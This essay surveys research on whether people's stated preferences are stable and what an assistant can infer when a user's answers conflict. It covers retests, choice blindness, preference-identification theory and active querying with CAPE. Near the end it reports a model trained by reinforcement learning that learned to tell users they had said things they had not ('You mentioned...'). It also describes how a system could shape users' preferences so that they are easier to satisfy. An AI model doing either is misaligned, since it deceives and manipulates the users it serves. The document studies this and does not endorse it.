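Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. When Boerstler and colleagues left out answers that took less than three, six or nine seconds, average stability in the second study stayed between 92% and 93%. People were slower when they departed from their usual choice. On the pair described above, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 for usual ones. Misclicks are also an unlikely cause, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

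People's answers were 99% stable for one uncontroversial pair in which the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs. The number of differences to compare therefore doesn't by itself explain why answers to the controversial pairs were less stable.

The best predictor of stability was how close in priority the two patients were for the person judging them. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers to get a weight for every feature, then added up the weighted features to give each patient a priority score. On controversial pairs, people's answers were more stable when the two scores were further apart (correlation 0.43). So a pair that divides the group can still be easy for someone who cares a lot about, say, dependents.

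Boerstler and colleagues call close pairs difficult, but they inferred difficulty from the weights and didn't ask people how hard each case was. Their measure is also partly circular, because they fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, including the repeated ones. If someone keeps switching between two patients, those patients' fitted scores move closer together. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to cases that appeared once, and closeness still predicted instability. In their data, people who used more features or took longer were less stable, though the link with time was weak.

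People who compare AI replies show much the same pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first called a reply "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" answers. The participants rated the strength of their own preferences, so the researchers didn't have to infer it, but a sample of ten people is very small.

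The standard model of choice predicts this pattern without any constructed preferences. If a user's utilities are fixed and p is the chance that they pick a particular option, the chance of getting the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

When one option's utility is higher by 3, the chance of choosing it (p) is 95%, and the two answers match 91% of the time. With a difference of 1 they match 61% of the time, and with no difference, 50%. A retest alone therefore can't show whether instability on close cases comes from fixed tastes plus random errors or from people building a new preference each time out of whatever comes to mind.

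### Slips or changing weights

To see whether people's weights changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. As a baseline, they invented a decision rule, applied it without error to the cases people had seen, and fitted models to the results. Those models agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

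Boerstler and colleagues take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the baseline contains no mistakes, and a person with fixed weights who sometimes made mistakes would also produce models that agreed less. Even in the baseline, where answers followed one rule perfectly, models fitted to separate sessions of 60 answers disagreed on about 11% of pairs. A new user who answers five questions gives a system much less data.

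Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six percentage points less than models of the same person in different sessions. This comparison probably understates how consistent people are, because the researchers fitted each model to only one session when comparing a person with themselves, but to all of a person's sessions when comparing different people.

The larger study provides better evidence of real change. Keswani and colleagues found that the further apart two sessions were, the less a person's models agreed. Random slips wouldn't produce that trend, since they are as likely after one day as after ten. The correlation was small, at −0.12, and the study covered only about two weeks.

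Some people changed much more than others. Keswani and colleagues divided people by how stable their answers were and how stable their fitted models were. Models trained on an individual's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for people unstable in both ways than for people stable in both. Predictions for the unstable group also generally got worse as time passed after training. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They might have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that which it was can't be determined from the choices alone.

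### Answers that may not express a preference

Sometimes people's answers change because they had no opinion to begin with. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy questions, asked months apart, were almost uncorrelated. He called answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

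*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its replies. The paper sorts those judgments into four categories and proposes a test for each.

| Category | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion and answers because the task requires it | Repeat the same question later and see whether the answer changes |
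| Constructed preference | The person puts a judgment together from whatever stands out at the time | Reword the question without changing its meaning and see whether the answer changes |
| Measurement artifact | The person misunderstands the task, or reads a term differently from other people | Look for illogical answers to clear cases, and for groups that interpret a question differently |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the person's values or tastes | Check that it holds over time and across wordings, predicts behavior and fits related attitudes |

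Ghafouri and colleagues use "measurement artifact" only for failures of the task itself. The name is confusing, because an answer that depends on the wording is also an artifact in the usual sense. The line between constructed and genuine preferences is blurry. Someone who builds a judgment from the same convictions every time will pass all the tests, even if they never retrieve a stored answer.

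Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these categories in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where someone rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers classified as a non-attitude. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, which they classified as a constructed preference. A third gave a reply that only repeated the prompt scores of 47 and 1, which they classified as a measurement artifact. In all, they counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

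The researchers reached these counts by reading each exchange and judging, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. This makes conflicting ratings of greetings non-attitudes almost automatically. They didn't use the tests in the table, which would have made all 44 cases non-attitudes because all had failed a retest. The counts also leave out everyone who rated consistently, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. The greeting example is still a useful warning for assistants that collect a thumbs up or down on every reply, since some replies contain nothing to have a preference about.

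### Consistency without repeated questions

Most datasets repeat few questions, so researchers have to look for inconsistency in other ways. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts, but nobody rated the same prompt twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues first searched this dataset for prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three pairs. Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

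The two security questions had average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, so individual differences nearly canceled out. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7. Overall, people rated the second wording as less harmful, and collecting more ratings wouldn't remove that gap. But one version mentioned ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, and a single researcher decided that they meant the same thing. Some raters may have seen a real difference.

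Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey on wording, with 15 people and two pairs of harm prompts. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, which is hard to reconcile with only two people having moved that far. The survey is weak evidence either way on whether wording changes people's answers.

Their second measure covers far more of the dataset. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, using labels on which three language models agreed. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

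inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of their ratings picked at random

A ratio well below 1 means that the person gave more similar ratings to prompts on the same theme than to prompts in general. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign that preferences are weak or absent.

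That interpretation is doubtful for this dataset, because prompts on one theme can range from innocent to dangerous. Suppose a careful rater scores five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because each is worse than the last, and her ratings of the other prompts are just as spread out. Her ratio is about 1, so under that interpretation she has no real view of privacy, even if she would give the same five scores next month.

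This matters for the paper's most striking result, that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To get verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above the midpoint. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If they used all 150 prompts, 17 changes would be about 11%, and only the sum of both counts would come close to 18.6%.

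The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. A developer who removed the other half to clean up the data might reduce noise, but would also make the verdicts stricter, perhaps without realizing it.

### When people don't report a swapped choice

Another way to test a preference is to show someone the option they rejected, tell them they picked it, and see whether they object. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. They often explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, an effect known as choice blindness.

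Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI replies is swapped. Each of 50 online workers read 20 pairs of replies and picked the better one in each. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. People reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

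One person picked a reply that explained Lucifer's link to the morning star through the planet Venus. When the page then showed them the other reply, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, they praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

But most of the unreported swaps didn't go like that. Wu used language models to compare each reason with the two replies, and then checked the results by hand:

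| What the person wrote | Number of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the reply they had chosen | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fit the reply they had originally chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 |
| Gave reasons too vague to match either reply | 71 |

The 69 reasons that fit the original choice suggest that people often remembered something about it, whether or not they noticed the swap. They may also have barely read the second page and explained the choice they thought they were looking at. The 71 vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", could have come from people rushing through a paid task.

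Some people may have noticed a swap but stayed quiet out of politeness. Text on the page stated that they had chosen the reply shown, and there was no button for reporting a mistake. To object, they had to use the box meant for their reasons to write that the page was wrong. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. A complaint about the reply's quality counted as a report only if the person also said that they hadn't chosen it.

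Some people probably had no strong preference. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of the pairs may have been closely matched. But Wu didn't ask how strongly people preferred each reply or have them choose again between the same two, so we can't tell from the 91% how many people lacked a preference. The best evidence that people adopted a choice they hadn't made is that in 42 of the swaps (21%), the reason they gave fit the swapped reply. Other experiments have found that swapped choices can change what people choose later, but Wu didn't test for this.

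In studies of moral attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed only between a third and a half of the swaps, but that was far more than with faces or AI replies. People may be better at noticing changes to views they care about. An assistant that shows a new user their profile and asks whether it is right relies on the same ability. A user who says nothing may agree with the entry, but they may also not have read it closely or not remember what they said.

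### Why a retest can't detect a steady bias

A retest detects influences that change between occasions. If a question biases people's answers in the same direction every time, the answers can be perfectly stable and still be wrong.

The earlier user slightly prefers short explanations, by 0.4 in utility. The table shows what happens when the assistant asks this user in a neutral way, and when it asks "Would you like a thorough explanation?", assuming its wording pushes the user either moderately or strongly toward yes. The numbers are invented and assume that the user answers afresh each time.

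| Question | Push toward thorough | Answers favoring thorough | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 40% | 52% |
| Leading, moderate push | 1.2 | 69% | 57% |
| Leading, strong push | 4.4 | 98% | 96% |

The neutral question looks the least reliable on retest, but it is the only one whose answers tend in the right direction. A designer who chose a question by its retest score would pick the most misleading one.

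The kidney studies have this limitation too. Shuffling the layout guards against a habit of picking the patient on the left, but people always answered by choosing between two patients. If choosing makes people give extra weight to the most important attribute, as it seemed to in the road-safety problem, it would do so in all ten sessions. If people instead had to say how many extra years of life would make up for two years less on the waiting list, their answers might be just as stable but imply different priorities.

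People's answers can also be stable because they misunderstand a question the same way each time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That person's ratings will be consistent, but they will mislead a developer who wanted to know which replies were emotionally supportive.

How strongly someone prefers an option helps predict whether they will give the same answer when asked the same question again. But it doesn't reveal a consistent bias, as the students' ratings in the 1971 betting experiment showed.

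Asking again in different words helps only if the new wording doesn't encourage the same answer as the first. "Would you like a thorough explanation?" and "Should I go into detail?" both invite a yes, so two yeses are weak confirmation. But if the user also says yes when offered a short explanation on another occasion, the assistant has good reason to doubt the first answer, even if the user would have repeated it every time the original question was asked.

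## What a system should infer when a user's answers conflict

Suppose a user says yes to a thorough explanation of back pain on Monday and yes to a short one on Thursday. They may have a definite preference that one of the questions failed to reveal, or they may have no preference about length. They may also want both to understand their back and to save time, and weigh the two differently on different days. Researchers have defended all three as general explanations of inconsistent answers, and each would lead an assistant to store something different.

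### Is there a preference to find?

The economist Charles Plott argued for hidden preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis is that everyone has coherent preferences but needs practice to act on them. People facing an unfamiliar task are prone to many biases, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they make considered choices that reflect what they wanted all along. The best evidence for this is from market experiments in which repetition and feedback made preference reversals rarer.

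In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson accepts that people often construct preferences, but argues that much of the evidence reflects the narrower problem that people find it hard to judge a feature by itself or to trade one feature off against another, so they rely on whatever comparison is in front of them. A shopper may not know whether a "medium" pillow would suit them, but could find out by sleeping on one. Simonson calls such underlying tastes inherent preferences. He thinks people can have them even for things that don't exist yet, and that they matter most when people experience the thing itself.

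According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his paper, Simonson also objects that researchers have often chosen methods that make construction as likely as possible, even when this makes the studies less realistic. This is a fair complaint about the studies with decoy laptops and social security numbers, but it is less convincing for the lung cancer problem, since doctors do have to describe treatments in terms of either survival or death.

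Other researchers think that people often have no existing preferences about unfamiliar matters. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people don't already have a complete ranking of their options. The case for this view is strongest when the question is new. If nobody has ever asked you whether an assistant should bring up last month's conversation, you probably haven't formed a preference about it.

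*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, points out that constructed preferences can be stable. It argues that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear, and that construction can affect how much people enjoy an experience as well as what they expect from it. If so, even a night on the pillow isn't a neutral test, because people may sleep better on a pillow they believe is a luxury one.

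A third view is that people's general values are stable but the way they apply them isn't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of decisions in which this could happen. A person evaluates the options separately on each thing they care about, weighs those evaluations against one another, and then decides. The weighing depends on context and sometimes doesn't produce a ranking. If only the weighing varies, a user who values clarity and brevity will consistently reject a reply that is less clear and longer, but waver over one that is clearer and longer. The kidney studies found this kind of pattern, though fixed tastes plus random slips would also produce it.

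The three views make different predictions about a new user:

| View | The user's first answers | After practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People discover preferences they already have | Unreliable, because the task is new | Answers settle in the same place whichever question came first |
| People construct preferences on unfamiliar matters | Depend on the question | Answers may settle, but where they settle depends on how the user started |
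| Values are stable but their application isn't | Steady on what matters, unsteady on tradeoffs | Close tradeoffs may keep changing |

Watching one user's answers settle isn't enough, because a person can become more settled through something an experimenter added. The students in Shen and Liu's experiment, for example, seemed surer of what they wanted after seeing a decoy. A better test would give similar users different opening questions, then the same practice, and check whether they end up with the same preferences.

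The third view is the most encouraging for a system meant to learn values, because unstable answers about cases needn't mean that the underlying values are unstable. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues argue in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but rather bad at following them. They cite a finding that people's preferences in conversations with AI models departed from their earlier survey answers. But this doesn't settle whether to believe the survey answers or the preferences in conversation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same difficulty, since it is unclear which level should have authority if people have preferences at several levels of abstraction and over several time horizons.

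### Why more answers can't settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make from behavior alone, no matter how much data it has. They treat behavior as the product of two hidden things: the person's preferences and a "planner" that turns those preferences into actions and includes all of the person's biases.

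Suppose the user who said yes to both explanations also picks the short one when the assistant offers a choice between them. Here are two descriptions of that user:

| What the user wants | How the user decides |
|---|---|
| Short explanations | Picks well between two options, but accepts anything offered alone |
| Thorough explanations | Impatiently grabs the quicker of two options, but accepts anything offered alone |

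Both descriptions predict all three answers. The assistant could ask whether the user later regretted picking the short explanation, but someone who believed the second description could say that impatience affects that answer too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this kind of explanation is always available, because for any behavior and any preferences, some planner produces that behavior from those preferences. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behavior no matter what the person wants. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data doesn't help.

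The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description, and find three absurd descriptions that are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
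- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do at every moment, and always fails.

Each of these descriptions adds almost nothing to a record of the behavior. A realistic description is longer because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. For any realistic description, there is also another of nearly the same length in which the person wants the opposite of everything and is systematically bad at getting it. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since you could invent one in which the realistic description is very short. The claim that realistic descriptions are more complex is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proved.

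In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. We could watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we would interpret that hand using many assumptions we already hold about people.

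Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People share many of these assumptions, which is why we often agree about what someone else wants. Asking the person doesn't remove the need for these assumptions. They cite research in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

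Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system may be able to avoid the problem just by assuming resource rationality, the idea that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so that many of their mistakes result from saving effort. A system that assumed this could rule out the person who wants the opposite of everything. It would also give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. But in the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so a system that simply gave slower answers more weight would tend to favor the exceptions.

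The result doesn't mean that every guess about a user is equally good. It means that a system has to assume something about which answers to trust before it can infer anything from a conflict, and its designers should be able to say what that assumption is. Several proposals exist for what the system should aim at, and each makes a different assumption. To compare them, imagine that an assistant can ask the back-pain user five questions over a few days and gets these answers:

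| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would you like a thorough explanation? | Yes |
| Would you like a short explanation? | Yes |
| Would you like links to the research? | No |
| Should I include research links or leave them out? | Leave them out |
| What do you need the explanation for? | To get back to work by Monday |

### Keeping only the rankings that no frame overturns

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying on people's choices only where those choices agree. They say a person unambiguously chooses x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed. Any pair that fails this test stays unranked.

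Suppose a user ranks three replies A, B, C under one frame and B, A, C under another, and always picks the highest-ranked reply available.

| Pair | First frame | Second frame | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | No ranking |
| A and C | A | A | A over C |
| B and C | B | B | B over C |

The system should never give this user C when it could give them A or B, but it has no grounds for choosing between A and B.

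This rule can't produce a circular ranking, which a trader could use as a money pump. Suppose it ranked A over B, B over C and C over A. A user who had to choose from all three couldn't pick B, because ranking A over B means the user never chooses B when A is available. The same reasoning rules out A and C, but the user has to pick one of the three, so the ranking is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can settle more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the user made.

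Their approach makes the normative assumption that choices deserve respect as choices, not as signs of something deeper, so it avoids having to separate preferences from biases. The approach can leave a lot undecided. In an example based on a jam experiment, a shopper picks strawberry over any other single flavor and over taking nothing, but walks away when there are thirty flavors. You could argue from these choices that strawberry is best for the shopper or that taking nothing is, and the approach keeps both possibilities.

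Designers also have to decide what counts as a frame. A user who wants short replies on their phone and long ones at their desk isn't contradicting themselves, because the setting changes what is useful to them. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition affects the experience of the outcome or only the act of choosing. Screen size affects the experience because it changes how easy a reply is to read. The order in which the assistant listed the options affects only the choosing, so it counts as a frame.

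Bernheim and Rangel allow a system to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This mistake doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Similarly, if the back-pain user said yes to a "thorough" answer thinking it meant two paragraphs, and the assistant was planning to write ten pages, the assistant could disregard that yes.

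Asking the user which answer should count doesn't settle the remaining conflicts, because the question is another choice with its own frame. Suppose a user plans on Sunday to read a thorough explanation on Monday, and on Monday picks the short one. If the assistant asks beforehand which decision should win, the user answers before facing Monday's choice, just as they did when making the plan. Bernheim and Rangel see no reason based on choice alone to let that answer overrule the others. Asking may still help the user think, but that is a different justification.

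From the five answers above, the assistant would infer that the user prefers no research links, since they gave the same answer in two different forms. It would leave the user's preference on length undecided. The fifth answer isn't a choice, so the rule doesn't directly apply to it. Checking a preference under two frames takes two questions, so five questions can check only two preferences. Even a preference that holds under both frames might reverse under a third.

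The rule also leaves pairs open because of ordinary slips. A user who picks the short option 73% of the time, with no framing effect, will give two different answers 39% of the time when asked twice. A more basic drawback for values is that the rule is least informative when they conflict, which is often when a person would want help. For example, it would give no answer if someone chose the road-safety program that saved more lives but named a cost that implied the opposite.

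### Learning from people the frame doesn't sway

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs the same person's choices under several frames, but a company usually sees each new user under only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what a company can learn from many users when it sees each of them under a single frame. In their example, an internet company wants to use customers' data for advertising, and 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

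Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The default affects what customers choose but not what they want.
- The two groups of customers are alike, as they would be if the company assigned the defaults at random.
- Customers who would choose the same thing under either default really prefer it.
- The default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, so nobody shares their data only when sharing isn't the default.

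Under these assumptions, the 40% who opted in went against the default, so they must prefer sharing. The 35% who opted out must prefer privacy. That leaves 25% who go along with whatever the default is. Consistent customers make up 75% of the total, and the share of them who prefer sharing is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%

The company still doesn't know what the other 25% want, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 25% do, to 65%, if all of them do. If some customers react against defaults, the fourth assumption fails and the data are consistent with any share from 5% to 100%.

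Goldin and Reck warn that people who follow a default often want different things from those who reject it, because people with more at stake are more likely to overrule a default. Matching the two groups on characteristics such as education may not remove the difference. A physical therapist who badly wants anatomical detail will turn down a short explanation, while a patient who mildly prefers a short one may accept whatever the assistant offers. If the assistant learned only from people who resist its suggestions, it would learn mostly about people like the therapist. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enroll.

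Those who think people often have no preference to discover may not want to fill the gap. Goldin and Reck cite the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff for the idea that inconsistent choosers may have no preference that matters for the decision. On that view, the 53% is the final answer because the other customers have no preference to add to it.

The method suits an assistant limited to five questions because each user needs to hear only one wording of each question. The company can vary the wording at random across users and use the saved questions for other topics. The method also shows which answers deserve the most weight. Under the opt-out default, 40 of every 65 customers who shared their data preferred to, but the other 25 went along with the default and may or may not have wanted to share. Everyone who refused preferred privacy. Likewise, if people tend to agree with an assistant's offers,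 the back-pain user's no to research links is stronger evidence than either yes. The two yeses show that this user goes along with questions about length, so any estimate of their preferred length would have to come from other people.

The third assumption, the normative one, fails if something misleads people in the same way under every frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who are impatient whichever option is the default. Their choices would be consistent, so the method would count the impatience as part of what they want.

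### What the user would endorse on reflection

A system could also try to infer what the user would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these informed preferences, and see them as a partial solution when people's preferences change because they learn something or think harder. In the betting experiments, for example, most of the students whom the experimenter challenged about their reversals changed at least one answer, and it seems reasonable to give more weight to what they said after seeing the problem.

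But reflection doesn't always lead to one answer. Two of those students heard the same arguments and refused to change anything. Armstrong and Mindermann describe 1974 work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. They may have understood the problem better, or the argument they had just heard may have been persuasive. To tell which, you would want to know whether they would have reached the same view after hearing the arguments in another order, or from someone on the other side.

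Some changes of mind don't make a person better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention people who take up a new way of life, and people who adapt their wishes to an oppressive or addictive environment. Their later preferences may be no more rational than their earlier ones. A system that aims at reflective preferences then has to decide which version of the person to listen to, or which changes are legitimate, and it can't decide this by asking which version is better informed.

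What the user would conclude on reflection is the hardest target to infer from five questions, because the assistant needs a model of how this person reasons. Few people reflect deeply on explanation length during setup, and most wouldn't want to. The last of the five answers, that the user needs to be back at work by Monday, would be the most useful because it gives a reason. On reflection, a user with that deadline would probably want clear steps first and anatomy later, if at all, but the user hasn't yet endorsed this inference. For a decision about medical treatment or care for a parent, it would be worth using all five questions to ask about reasons and then checking the conclusion with the user.

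### Standards other than satisfying preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, and treat a user's preferences as evidence of how to do so rather than as its final target. They accept that a single score for how much a user likes each option works well enough in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one thing for another, but they think it fails for an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life over a long time.

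A system can satisfy preferences by changing them. *Constructive Alignment* argues that if satisfaction is the only measure, you can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how this could happen without any intent to manipulate. Suppose a system is uncertain which preferences are a person's real ones, and it can push the person toward new preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Even if the system assigns a low probability to the new preferences being real, pushing may have a higher expected score, because the system would satisfy them so completely if they were real.

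Another reason is that people sometimes have no ranking to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. A system that has to score each option will choose one anyway. In their view, a good assistant would recognize that the choice is hard, help the person understand it, and leave the decision to them. It would also admit uncertainty about what the user wants and avoid carrying a preference from one context into another without good reason.

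Somebody has to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should decide this collectively, and they don't offer a complete list of standards. Until society does, a company's view of good assistance could replace the user's preferences. The standards are also too general to settle many details. A good assistant explains back pain accurately and mentions the symptoms that need a doctor, but that standard doesn't determine whether the explanation should be 100 words or 1,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so this target has to be combined with one of the others.

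The assistant can learn more from five questions when it doesn't have to ask about anything the standards already settle. The standards also give it a reasonable way to respond when the answers conflict. It could give the back-pain user a short set of steps first, since they want to be at work by Monday, and offer the longer explanation underneath. It could record that they don't want research links with explanations like this one, and leave the length entry blank.

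## How a system chooses its questions, and what unstable preferences do to that choice

An assistant that can ask only five questions could ask everyone the same five, or it could use active querying, which means choosing each question based on earlier answers to learn as much as possible from it. Doctors do this when they take a history. If a patient with back pain mentions a numb foot, the next question will probably be about nerves. Active querying saves a lot of time when the answers reflect preferences the user already had. When the user forms preferences while answering, the assistant ends up choosing each new question based on preferences that its earlier questions helped create.

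### Starting from what other users want

Bose and colleagues built a system called CAPE (PEP in an earlier version) that does most of its learning before a new user arrives. It learns from other users' complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. With each new user, it picks a question, gets an answer and updates its estimate of the whole profile, including preferences it hasn't asked about. After five questions, it passes the estimated profile to a language model, which writes the reply.

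One version of CAPE sorts users into types. Suppose that half of all users are technical readers and half are plain readers, and that 90% of technical readers want links to research, compared with 10% of plain readers. (These numbers are invented.) A new user says they want links. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this user is a technical reader:

P(technical | yes) = P(yes | technical) × P(technical) / P(yes) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%

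The system can now predict preferences it hasn't asked the user about. If 80% of technical readers and 20% of plain readers want anatomical diagrams, the chance that this user wants them rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

To choose its questions, the system needs a measure of its own uncertainty. The usual one is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each type and the sum covers all the types. Two equally likely types give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The information gain of a question is the amount by which the system expects the answer to reduce its entropy:

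information gain = H(before the answer) − average H(after the answer)

The average weights each possible answer by how likely it is. Before the question about links, the entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards the system will be 90% sure of one type or the other, so the entropy will be 0.47 bits and the information gain is 0.53 bits. A question about numbered steps, which 60% of technical readers and 50% of plain readers want, has an information gain of less than 0.01 bits, because the answer barely helps the system tell the two types apart. The system would ask about links first, then recalculate the gain of every remaining question.

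The version of CAPE that worked best uses linear regression, without types, to predict each preference from the answers so far. It scores each question by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the other preferences. In one test, the task was to explain why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asked two simulated users about conversational tone. It then asked the user who strongly wanted it about humor, and the user who strongly didn't want it about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE had found all three preferences that mattered to each user.

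### How much the questions added

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with several alternatives. One was a language model instructed to ask about the user's preferences. Another was the same model after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for asking questions that led to a final reply that fit the user well. A third, the population average, used no questions and based the reply on a typical user. In the scores below, 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply based on the user's full profile.

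| Method | Questions | Medicine | Competition math | Social reasoning | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with instructions | 5 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Same model after reinforcement learning | 5 | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| Population average | 0 | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

CAPE easily beat the reinforcement-learning model. In social reasoning and commonsense, CAPE scored higher after one question than that model did after 15. But the population average, which requires no questions, also beat the reinforcement-learning model in three of the four subjects. After five questions, CAPE scored only four to six points higher than the population average.

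Choosing those questions cleverly made even less difference. When CAPE picked them at random, with everything else unchanged, it needed six questions to do as well as it otherwise did with five. On the judges' original scale, which ran up to 5, the best adaptive rule scored 0.01 higher than random choice in every subject, no more than the scores varied between repeated runs. In math, information gain did slightly worse than random choice. Bose and colleagues conclude that what the system infers from an answer matters far more than which question it asked.

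These results help in deciding how much a system should ask. A question can provide information, but it can also create an artifact. Using the population average can't create one in the new user, because it doesn't involve asking them anything. If most of the benefit is available without questions, a system should ask only where it expects users to differ a lot. However, the average serves unusual users badly, so the physical therapist with back pain would get a reply suited to a more typical user.

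The reinforcement-learning model failed by settling on a fixed routine. In one medical case, it asked eight users with different preferences the same three opening questions. The model received only one score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped, and there are nearly 1.9 million ways to ask five of 20 possible questions in order.

In a variant of the experiment with more talkative simulated users, the model learned to claim that they had said things they hadn't. It began its questions with "You mentioned", and told one user, for example, that they had mentioned a preference for solving problems collaboratively. The simulated users didn't correct it. Real people might not either, since most people in Wu's experiment didn't object when a page showed them the wrong reply as their own choice. Nobody designed these leading questions; the model learned to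 ask them through training that rewarded it only for the final reply.

### Simulated users don't make up preferences

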